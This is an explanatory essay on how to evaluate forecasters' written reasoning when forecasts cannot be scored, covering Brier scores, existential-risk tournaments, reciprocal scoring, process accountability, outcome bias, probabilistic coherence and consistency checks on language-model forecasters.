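# Judging the Quality of Forecast Reasoning on Questions That Never Resolve

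## Forecasts that cannot be scored, and why people look at the reasoning instead

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probabilities of future events by weighing evidence rather than taking them from a statistical model. Researchers study it mainly through tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions and the organisers compare the answers with what happened. Some people are much more accurate than others and remain so from year to year. Researchers call the best of them superforecasters.

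Scoring a forecast's accuracy requires an outcome. Many of the forecasts that governments and foundations most want will not resolve in time to be useful, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Some will never resolve, such as the number of lives a policy would have saved had anyone adopted it. These forecasts often come with a written explanation, which readers can judge today. Whether that judgement can replace an accuracy score is an open question.

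### Scoring a forecast

A question resolves when its answer becomes known. For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure of accuracy is then the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. On 20 December 2013, for instance, a forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. If the talks did not resume, the score is 0.02², or 0.0004. If they did, it is 0.98², or about 0.96. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (An older version of the formula adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles all these figures.)

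The Brier score has a property that makes it suitable for tournaments: forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose an event has a true probability q and a forecaster reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when p equals q. The second term is luck, which no forecaster can remove and which can easily outweigh skill on a single question. If an event has a true probability of 10%, a forecaster who says 10% will still score worse than one who says 30% whenever the event happens. A few scores therefore mean little, but the *FAQ* of the forecasting site Metaculus explains that scores become a better measure of a forecaster over many forecasts on different topics.

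A rationale is the written explanation that a forecaster gives with a probability. The forecaster who gave the 2% wrote two sentences, saying that time was running out and that the United States still wanted nuclear weapons on the agenda, while Kim had not signalled any willingness to discuss them. The example comes from *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which analyses rationales from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament, a geopolitical forecasting contest that the American intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Rationales were optional and mostly short. Of the 424,764 in the full dataset, about 175,000 were one of ten stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast". The 55,463 that the researchers kept had a median length of 35 words.

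Even so, forecasters have written a great many rationales. RAND, an American research organisation, counts 183,752 of them alongside 200,901 forecasts in the archive of a forecasting platform it has since closed.

### Four kinds of question that escape scoring

Some questions will resolve only after decades, too late to help anyone decide what to do now. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance, in which questions that resolve soon can be scored rigorously but may have little bearing on the long-run risk, while those that plainly matter may take decades to resolve.

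In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) examined past exercises that forecast ten years or more ahead and found it hard to learn much of value from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to check, and very few of the studies were designed in a way that allowed confident conclusions about what had made a forecast accurate.

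A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some other event, the antecedent, takes place. If the antecedent never happens, there is nothing to score the forecast against. The North Korea question was conditional. The 2% applied only if the United States did not first announce a delay in handing wartime command of South Korean forces to South Korea. If it had announced a delay, the forecast could not have been scored, however good or bad it was.

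Forecasts about AI often include conditions of this sort. In a 2022 survey, forecasters estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, has arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster answered 1%. If no such AI has arrived by 2070, nobody will be able to score that answer.

**Counterfactual questions** ask what would have happened if the past had gone differently, or what a policy would do if someone adopted it now, with everything else unchanged. IARPA's FOCUS programme studied the first kind, asking how history would have differed if a certain actor had done something else on a certain date. Since nobody can re-run history, the programme tested its methods by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, where the answers can be known. Applying the results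 to real history requires the further assumption that people who are good at predicting simulations are also good at judging what would have happened in the real world.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why a pair of conditional forecasts often cannot be used to measure a policy's effect. Its example is a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Forecasters could give the expected number of deaths if the government imposes a mandate and the expected number if it does not. The difference would not isolate the effect of masks, because a government is more likely to impose a mandate when deaths are already high.

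Suppose, for example, that a mild pandemic and a severe one are equally likely. The mild one kills 100,000 people without a mask mandate and 80,000 with it, and the severe one kills 500,000 without and 400,000 with, so the mandate prevents a fifth of the deaths in either case. The government imposes the mandate nine times in ten if the pandemic is severe and one time in ten if it is mild. A perfectly informed forecaster should then expect 368,000 deaths given a mandate and 140,000 given none. Both forecasts are correct, but anyone who reads the difference between them as the effect of the policy will wrongly conclude that the mandate increases deaths.

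The paper's proposed remedy is to ask about a policy implemented immediately, all else equal. This isolates the policy's effect but makes the question impossible to resolve, because even if a government adopts the policy, observers never see the same world without it.

If a forecast asks whether humanity will go extinct and the answer is "yes", nobody is left to record it. This also undermines the incentive to report honest beliefs, which made the Brier score useful. Forecasters can be scored only if humanity survives, and their score is then p², where p is the probability they gave to extinction. Lower scores are better, so the best answer is zero, whatever they believe. Whenever scores can be given, an honest forecaster who thinks the risk is 10% will score worse than a careless one who says it is zero.

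These categories overlap. The question about extinction by 2100 given artificial general intelligence by 2070 is long-dated, conditional and about extinction all at once.

### What survival would teach

If humanity is still here in 2100, the question of whether AI would cause extinction by then will have resolved, and forecasts on it can be scored. But the scores will provide surprisingly little evidence about who had the better estimate.

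In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought superforecasters and subject experts together to forecast threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the median domain expert gave 3%. Extinction here includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The experts' figure is about eight times as high, and a government might well act differently depending on which figure it believed.

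If humanity survives, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.0038², or about 0.000014, and the experts' is 0.03², or 0.0009, both of which are excellent. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each forecast made the actual outcome, better shows how much an observer can learn from that outcome. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%, so the ratio is about 1.03. An observer who initially considered the two forecasts equally credible should end up about 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' forecast.

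The same calculation for other questions in the tournament gives the following.

| Event caused by AI | Median superforecaster | Median domain expert | Likelihood ratio for the lower forecast if the event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 1.0002 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.01 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 1.03 |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 1.11 |

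Tournaments make up for weak evidence like this by asking many questions. It would take about 112 independent questions like the one on extinction by 2100, all ending in survival, to reach a ratio of 20 to 1, but there is only one human species to ask about. An extinction would be much stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 8 in the experts' favour, but nobody would be alive to use it.

A reader choosing between 0.38% and 3% could believe whoever has done best on questions that have resolved, but so far track records don't settle the choice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviewed the 38 of 172 XPT questions that then had known outcomes and found that superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. Across participants, the correlations between short-run accuracy and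 beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. Thirty-eight questions are thin evidence, and a longer record might separate the two groups, but the next batch doesn't resolve until 2030.

### Turning to the reasoning, and the validation gap

When a forecast cannot be scored, readers can still check whether its rationale gets the facts right, considers how often similar things have happened before, and deals with the obvious objections. Many readers want to see the reasoning even when forecasts can be scored. *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that skilled forecasters probably have in-depth discussions about AI, but that what reaches the public does little to help readers improve their own picture of the world. Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to understanding, since a forecaster can be right for the wrong reasons,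 or have a sound theory and be unlucky.

A reasoning score is a rating of a rationale's quality, made by people or software without knowing the outcome. Its validity on a given kind of question is how strongly it correlates with accuracy on questions of that kind. In a recent study, Karvetski and colleagues had a language model look for sixty reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, in each of 55,463 rationales, and combined the results into a single score. That score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts. When they averaged over a forecaster's questions in a season, which cancels out much of the luck, the correlation with the forecaster's accuracy was 0.51. The score was therefore informative about accuracy on these questions, which were geopolitical and stayed open for weeks or months. Karvetski and colleagues leave open whether the method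 works in other domains.

Calculating a correlation requires both a reasoning score and an accuracy score for each forecast, but forecasts on the four kinds of question above have no accuracy scores. Researchers can therefore measure the validity of reasoning scores only on questions that resolve. The validation gap is that people want reasoning scores mainly for questions where this validity cannot be measured.

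Suppose someone reads two rationales about extinction by 2100 and gives more weight to the probability with the better rationale, expecting it to be closer to the truth. They are assuming that validity on this question is above zero. Using the figure of 0.19 to decide how much more weight to give requires a stronger assumption, that a reasoning score works about as well for human extinction as it did for diplomacy in 2013. More tournament data of the same sort will not settle whether these assumptions hold, because the calculation includes only questions that resolved.

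How much can be scored depends on the type of question. Long-dated forecasts can be scored once their questions resolve, and old forecasts may provide some scores sooner. Researchers can score conditional forecasts when the condition is met, though these cases may differ from those where it is not. Counterfactuals about real history can never be scored, and neither can extinction questions whose answer turns out to be "yes".

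Forecasters may also reason differently when they don't expect to be scored. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the XPT barely moved either side. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views as the risk of an embarrassing score receded. If that is right, a rationale about 2100 may be closer to advocacy than one about next month, and a way of scoring rationales that identifies careful thinking about next month could reward skilful advocacy about 2100.

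People respond to the validation gap in three main ways. Some use reasoning scores as a proxy for accuracy, arguing that the habits that make short-range forecasts accurate probably help with long-range ones too. Others would judge arguments by the truth of their premises and the strength of their inferences, without treating the result as an estimate of accuracy. Sceptics hold that people should give no special credence to a forecast nobody can score, however good its rationale.

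## The case for letting judged reasoning stand in for accuracy

Governments already act on long-range judgements that nobody has scored. For example, an official worried about engineered pandemics may ask a trusted expert to pick the best countermeasure, then act on the answer. Karger and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper on existential risk that researchers can improve on this by evaluating such judgements systematically. Even an imperfect measure of their quality may be better than no measure.

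### A silver standard

Karger and colleagues treat accuracy against real outcomes as the gold standard. They want to add a "silver standard", which measures how well forecasters predict one another's judgements. These judgements can be probabilities, but also opinions about which explanation is most insightful or which question is most worth asking. A reasoning score fits easily into this scheme because one team can rate a rationale while another tries to predict the rating.

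The practical advantage is fast feedback, without which people rarely improve at a task. A forecaster who predicts another team's 25-year forecast of engineered pandemics can learn within days how closely the prediction matched that forecast.

Karger and colleagues would trust a silver-standard measure only where researchers can show that it reduces noise, reduces bias or predicts objective indicators. Noise is random variation, such as estimates of extinction risk that swing from month to month without news. Bias is consistent error in one direction. Objective indicators are events that resolve soon and bear on the long-run question. For a forecast that AI will upend white-collar employment by 2040, they could be early warning signs that experts have named in advance.

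Researchers can measure noise without knowing any outcomes, from how much the estimates vary. They can also catch some inconsistencies, such as when someone gives war a lower probability over the next three years than over the first year alone. But a group whose members all answer 1% every month has no noise and may still be badly wrong. A silver-standard measure is tied to events only if it predicts objective indicators.

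### How reciprocal scoring works

The main tool in the proposal is reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues had set out in 2021. It has four steps.

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records on questions that have resolved.
2. They divide these forecasters into two teams. Members of a team share information and argue with each other, but the teams do not communicate.
3. Each forecaster tries to predict the median forecast of the other team.
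4. The organisers calculate the medians and pay each forecaster more, the smaller the squared gap between that person's forecast and the other team's median.

The squared gap between a forecaster's answer and the other team's median can be calculated without waiting to see whether the event happens. If one team's median for some catastrophe is 4%, a member of the other team who answered 6% has a squared gap of 0.0004, while one who answered 14% has a squared gap of 0.01.

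Because the scheme rewards agreement, forecasters need a reason to agree on the truth rather than on an easier answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Once they do, nobody can gain by switching alone, so zero is as stable as the other two answers.

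Suppose Anna always does the serious work. Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does, and all three expect serious work to lead to the same answer. If the prize is large enough, Bob and Charlie will do the work too, because they cannot win otherwise.

A more general version of the argument treats research as a way of buying a noisy reading of the truth. A forecaster's payoff is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − C(e),

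where θ is the true answer, f is the forecast, m is the average forecast of the others and C(e) is the cost of effort e. The number α measures how much the forecaster cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. Effort buys a reading of θ whose error is zero on average and has variance 1/e. If everyone else reports their reading, a forecaster's own reading is the best available guess of both θ and m, so honest reporting pays best.

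When there are very many forecasters, the others' errors cancel out, and each forecaster's expected payoff becomes −(α + π)/e − C(e). A larger prize makes more effort worthwhile, even though nobody ever observes θ.

The organisers still have to guard against forecasters ignoring evidence, colluding and being lazy. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language may ignore it because the other team probably hasn't seen it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Anonymity makes it harder for friends on opposite teams to coordinate their answers. To discourage laziness, Karger and colleagues suggest contests within each team, in which outside judges rate rationales for creativity, logical rigour and factual accuracy. Reciprocal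 scoring would then depend partly on reasoning scores.

The case also depends on who takes part. In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that strong forecasters in a weak group will correctly predict that the others will give weak answers, and everyone will converge on those. This is the reason for insisting on superforecasters, who can expect good work from each other.

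### Tests against real outcomes

Karger and colleagues tested whether the method reduces accuracy, using questions that resolved. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups. One group could win prizes for coming close to the outcomes, another could win them for coming close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

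The main measure of error used each person's middle estimate. A broader measure used five points from each person's range of estimates. Lower figures are better, and zero is the average error of the lottery group.

| Basis for prizes | People | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
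| Closeness to the superforecaster panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters, closeness to the outcome | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the participants who aimed at the panel did about as well as those who aimed at the outcome (p = 0.40). They did slightly worse on the broader measure (p = 0.03). Both groups clearly beat the lottery group.

This is good evidence that predicting skilled people's forecasts can substitute for predicting events, at least over a few weeks. But the experiment was easier than the real application in two ways. First, participants were told that superforecasters are very accurate and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, and some of the benefit may have come from this advice. Second, the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on outcomes, which gave them a reason to be accurate that a panel would not have on a question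 that never resolves.

Karger and colleagues then tried the full two-team design on policy questions that cannot resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They gave one forecast for the world as it was and others that assumed the immediate adoption of each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a bundle of a mask mandate, mask production and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000.

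Later research on the pandemic supports only part of this ranking. The forecasters put a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom, and a study of 114 European areas by Sharma and colleagues (2021) also found that restrictions on large gatherings had relatively little effect. The forecasters' favourite single policy was the stay-at-home order. Several studies found weak evidence for such orders, though the one in the tournament was stricter than most real ones.

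The forecasts of actual deaths could be checked, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the count was just under 379,000. That error is about twice the largest effect the forecasters expected from any policy. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, and the forecasters typically gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By the end of September the count had reached almost 317,000. The ranking of policies could still be right despite the wrong baseline, and two related misses are a small sample. But they show that skilled people offered a prize for predicting each other's forecasts can make the same error.

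### Agreement without truth

The model of reciprocal scoring helps explain how such errors survive. In the model, forecasters' errors are independent. Suppose instead that everyone relies on the same flawed source, so every reading is too low by b. All the forecasts and their average fall by b, but the gaps between forecasts stay the same, so the prizes don't change.

A forecaster who discovers the error has an incentive to correct only part of it. The best forecast is a weighted average of the corrected reading and the expected forecast of the others, who have not corrected theirs. If agreement is weighted three times as heavily as accuracy (π = 3α), the forecaster's best choice is to correct only a quarter of the error b.

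Karger and colleagues accept that teams may agree because they share misconceptions, and they say the problem is worse for policy questions because no outcome can show the mistake. Agreement with published research also offers limited reassurance. Alexander compared the COVID-19 forecasts with what he considered the best paper on the subject and found the ranking roughly reasonable. But he would not have been very impressed by a perfect match, since the forecasters could have found the same paper and copied its results.

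Forecasters can also score well by using what they know about each other. After the COVID-19 tournament, Karger and colleagues asked participants whether they had reported their true beliefs. Of the 19 who responded, 12 said they always had. The other seven had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. All seven had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Five thought they could identify patterns in how forecasters would respond. Most respondents therefore behaved as the theory predicts, but a substantial minority departed from their true beliefs within two weeks.

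The shortcut becomes easier when a group's views are well known. Karger and colleagues say that the method fails if forecasters can guess the other team's opinions without doing the work. This is now a problem for questions about AI and extinction, because the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is public. A superforecaster who privately believes 3% can expect a larger prize for answering close to 0.38%, even without knowing anything about AI. If both teams were domain experts, an answer near 3% would earn the larger prize instead. The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, so this concern applies to forecasts that people already cite.

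Scoblic and colleagues (2021) suggested a version for topics with entrenched camps, in which forecasters predict what each school of thought would say. This rewards people for understanding views they reject, but somebody still has to decide which school to believe.

### Scoring a rationale by its effect on readers

Reciprocal scoring mostly concerns forecasts. For rationales, Karger and colleagues propose a measure of persuasiveness, the average drop in readers' Brier scores after they read the rationale:

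persuasiveness = average of [(p − o)² − (p′ − o)²]

Here p is a reader's forecast before reading the rationale, p′ is the forecast afterwards, and o is the outcome. Suppose a reader moves from 30% to 20% and the event does not happen. The reader's Brier score falls from 0.09 to 0.04, so the rationale scores 0.05. If the event does happen, the Brier score rises from 0.49 to 0.64, so the rationale scores −0.15.

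The formula is meant for a tournament in which teams try to improve each other's forecasts. A team gains nothing by persuading its opponents of something false, because the opponents' scores get worse when the question resolves. The formula doesn't use readers' opinions of the rationale.

Without an outcome, the organisers can see that the reader moved by ten percentage points, but they cannot tell whether the move helped. If the event's true probability is q, the expected gain is

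0.05(1 − q) − 0.15q = 0.05 − 0.2q,

which is positive only if q is below 25%, the midpoint between the old and new forecasts. To decide whether the rationale helped, the organisers would have to know on which side of 25% the truth lies. If they knew that, they would have little need of the reader's forecast. A score for movement alone would reward a misleading rationale as much as a helpful one, provided that both moved readers equally far.

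Organisers could use the measure indirectly by identifying writers whose rationales have reliably improved forecasts on questions that resolved, then giving those writers more weight on questions that will not. This would be a reasonable policy if the same skill works on both kinds of question. It would also require readers who are willing to change their forecasts, and the two sides in the XPT barely changed theirs.

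### Holding forecasters to account for their process

Judging rationales might improve forecasts even if the scores were poor at identifying the best forecasts. People who expect to explain how they reached a conclusion may think harder about it. They also have less to fear from bad luck, which can ruin an accuracy score but doesn't change whether they looked for relevant evidence.

Psychologists call this "process accountability", rather than outcome accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability improves judgement, when it makes no difference and when it does harm. In an interview with the journalist Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability nearly always changes how people make decisions, but sometimes by making them conform to their audience. It helps when people know before deciding that they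 will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know. Reciprocal scoring also depends on people not knowing their audience's views.

Most experiments supporting process accountability lasted a single session and used tasks whose answers the experimenters already knew. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, describes the benefits seen in these experiments and the experiments' limitations. The last season of the Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament, from August 2014 to June 2015, provided a longer test on real events. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing research teams, taught forecasters a set of guidelines, such as looking up how often similar events had happened before. It then randomly assigned them to accountability for accuracy, for process, or for both equally.

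Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as frequent updating. The other half was a reasoning score. About ten trained forecasters rated each rationale from one to five for its usefulness and for how insightfully the writer had applied the guidelines.

Accountability for accuracy produced the best forecasts. On the older, doubled version of the Brier score, the accuracy group's averaged forecasts scored 0.28, the mixed group's 0.30 and the process group's 0.33. Individual forecasters in the accuracy and process groups performed similarly on early questions, but those in the accuracy group did better on later ones, perhaps because they paid more attention to what they could learn from outcomes.

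Forecasters whose rationales were rated more useful also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.27. But the group rewarded for good process was not more accurate than the others. Raters scored its rationales higher mainly because they were longer and applied more of the guidelines, as one would expect if some people were writing to please the raters.

The process group's rationales helped readers more. Readers changed their forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group's rationales. About 85% of all these changes were improvements, and the average improvement was about the same for both groups' rationales. On these questions, a change in forecast alone would have been a fairly good sign that a rationale had helped.

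Nobody can learn from the outcome of a question that never resolves, so the accuracy group's advantage would not be available. The useful comparison is therefore between process accountability and no accountability. A group that received neither training nor scores averaged 0.41 in the same season, considerably worse than the process group. But these forecasters had joined by a different route rather than being randomly assigned from the same pool, so the gap is only weak evidence that process accountability helps.

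### How quickly the link fades

All of these results come from questions that resolved within months. Karger and colleagues expect accuracy to decline as the horizon lengthens, and they sketch the decline with a simple formula:

accuracy after t years = short-run accuracy × d^√t

They set d at 0.75 for forecasters who must wait for the outcome and at 0.9 for forecasters under reciprocal scoring. They reason that people become bolder and rely more on pet theories when feedback is far away, and that quick feedback from other forecasters should restrain them. With these values, a ten-year forecast keeps 40% of its short-run accuracy without reciprocal scoring and 72% with it. For a forecast made in 2022 about 2100, the figures are 8% and 39%.

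The case for reciprocal scoring on long-run questions depends heavily on the difference between these two values of d, and both are guesses. "No one yet knows how fast predictive links will fade," Karger and colleagues write. They propose to find out by comparing reciprocal forecasts made in one year with outcomes over the next few years, and by using conditional trees, which break a distant risk into a sequence of earlier events. Until then, they suggest that for one to three years ahead, policymakers give weight to forecasts scored against outcomes, and for four to ten years ahead, to reciprocal forecasts. They advise caution about very long-run forecasts of either kind.

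## The case for judging arguments on their own terms: can good reasoning be defined apart from accuracy?

Anyone who uses a reasoning score as a stand-in for accuracy has to guess how closely the two are linked on questions that nobody can check. Some people avoid this guess by valuing good reasoning for itself. On their view, later events can't change how well reasoned a forecast was on the day someone made it.

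### Good reasoning and bad luck

Suppose a volcano has erupted in 3 of the past 300 years. One forecaster looks up this record, finds no sign of unusual activity and gives a 1% chance of an eruption next year. Another has a dream about lava and says 90%. If the volcano erupts, the careful forecaster's Brier score is 0.98 and the dreamer's is 0.01, where lower is better. Few people would conclude that the dreamer had reasoned better, even though the dreamer's forecast was more accurate.

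People accept this distinction easily but have trouble applying it. Psychologists call the problem outcome bias, judging the quality of a decision by a result the decision maker could not have known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performed a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

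The bias also appeared in simple gambles, where nobody could suspect the decision maker of overlooking a medical detail. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

After the medical experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. A successful outcome raised the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Among people who said outcomes should not count, it still raised them by 0.64 standard deviations.

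Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can reasonably treat a disaster as a sign of carelessness. A rationale reduces the need for this indirect evidence because readers can see much of what the forecaster knew. If a question never resolves, its outcome can't bias people rating the rationale.

### What makes reasoning good

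The volcano example doesn't explain why looking up the record is better than trusting a dream. Evidentialists, such as the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, hold that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence. Of the two, only the record is evidence about eruptions. Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. They would say people who consult records are right more often than people who consult dreams.

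Reliabilism defines good reasoning in terms of accuracy, as reasoning that tends to get things right. On this view, a reasoning score for a forecast about 2100 is partly a claim about how accurate such forecasts tend to be, so the validation gap applies in full.

Evidentialists use a well-known thought experiment in which an evil demon invents all of a person's experiences, but the experiences match an ordinary person's in every detail. Nearly all of this person's beliefs about the world are false, and so are most of the conclusions they draw from those beliefs by careful thought. Yet the person seems no less reasonable than anyone else. If that is right, reasoning can be good even when it is unreliable.

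Reliabilists also have to say which process they are evaluating. Suppose someone estimates extinction risk from the history of earlier technologies. Their method can be described as extrapolating from the past, which may work well for next month's oil price, or as extrapolating to an unprecedented catastrophe, which has no track record. Both descriptions are true, but the forecast looks justified only under the first.

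But evidentialists have to explain what it means for a body of evidence to support 3% rather than 0.38%. For the volcano, the record suggests a number. For AI catastrophe, reasonable people with much the same evidence disagree by a factor of eight. The natural way to settle such a dispute would be to check how often events happen given similar evidence, which is a test of accuracy.

### The standard with a proof

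Coherence means that a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability. Unlike other standards of good reasoning, it comes with a mathematical proof that people who violate it could do better.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.2 chance of a catastrophe and, when answering a separate question, a 0.9 chance of no catastrophe. These probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to show what is wrong with this. Someone who considers these probabilities fair prices will pay $0.20 for a ticket worth $1 if the catastrophe happens and $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.10 and only one pays $1, so the forecaster loses $0.10 whether or not the catastrophe happens.

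De Finetti also showed that incoherent probabilities are needlessly inaccurate. Here is what happens if the forecaster lowers both numbers by 0.05.

| Probabilities for catastrophe and no catastrophe | Summed squared error if it happens | Summed squared error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45 | 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 |
| 0.15 and 0.85 | 0.7225 + 0.7225 = 1.445 | 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.045 |

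The coherent pair is more accurate in both cases. Philosophers call this accuracy dominance. To see why it works, call the two probabilities p and r, and let e = p + r − 1 be the amount by which they exceed 1. If the catastrophe happens, subtracting half the excess from each gives

(p − e/2 − 1)² + (r − e/2)² = (p − 1)² + r² − e²/2.

The error falls by e²/2 whether or not the catastrophe happens. In the example, e is 0.1, so the error falls by 0.005.

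No other pair of probabilities can score better than a coherent pair in both outcomes. A forecaster who believes 15% gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 15%. A pair that scored better in both outcomes would also have a better expected score, which is impossible.

De Finetti's result uses squared error. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce extended the argument to a wider family of accuracy measures and concluded that anyone who wants accurate beliefs has a reason to be coherent. The choice of measure matters. With absolute gaps instead of squared ones, both pairs in the table score 1.7 if the catastrophe happens and 0.3 if it doesn't, so the coherent pair has no advantage. There are good reasons to reject absolute gaps, since they would reward someone who believes the probability is 15% for reporting zero, but this is an argument about how to measure accuracy. Readers can check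 coherence without waiting for an outcome, but this proof that coherence matters relies on accuracy.

### How little coherence rules out

The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is coherent if they give survival 99.62%, and the experts' 3% is coherent if they give survival 97%, but 90% for extinction and 10% for survival would be coherent too. If no catastrophe happens, someone who gave it 0.9 and its absence 0.1 has a summed error of 1.62, while the incoherent forecaster in the table has an error of 0.05. The theorem guarantees that some coherent pair has a lower error than a given incoherent pair, but many other coherent pairs may have a much higher one.

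Davis (2013) similarly argues in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* that, for automated reasoning and models of the mind, theorems like de Finetti's show that some probabilistic model exists, but not that it is useful for the task at hand.

The theorem also doesn't show which number is wrong. If the 0.9 came from weeks of research and the 0.2 from a guess, the forecaster should probably change only the guess, to 0.1. The guaranteed gain also applies only to the combined score on the two questions. If the catastrophe happens, the forecaster who moved from 0.2 to 0.15 scores worse on the question of whether it would happen.

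### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Coherence could still be a useful sign of accuracy if forecasters who understand the world contradict themselves less. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with eight language models, prompted in different ways. They generated sets of logically related questions, asked each question separately and applied ten consistency checks. Their main measure of inconsistency is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. By this measure, forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite just fail the check, and the 0.2 and 0.9 above would give the trader about twice as much profit.

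The questions had resolved by the end of August 2024, so the researchers could compare inconsistency with Brier scores. A positive correlation means that the more inconsistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Check | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
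| The chance of both A and B fits the chances of each | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check involving conditional probabilities was the best predictor of accuracy and worked on both sets of questions. The check comparing an event with its opposite was a much worse predictor. On the news questions, forecasters who did better on that check were, if anything, less accurate.

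Part of the explanation may be that some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question is never inconsistent about a question and its opposite, or about two wordings of the same question. But this forecaster fails the conditional check, because its answers imply a probability of 0.5 times 0.5, or 0.25, that two events both happen, and it would answer 0.5.

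These correlations compare only a small number of forecasters, and stronger models tend to do better across tasks. Errors on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The conditional check did clearly better than the exam, but the ten checks combined did only slightly better.

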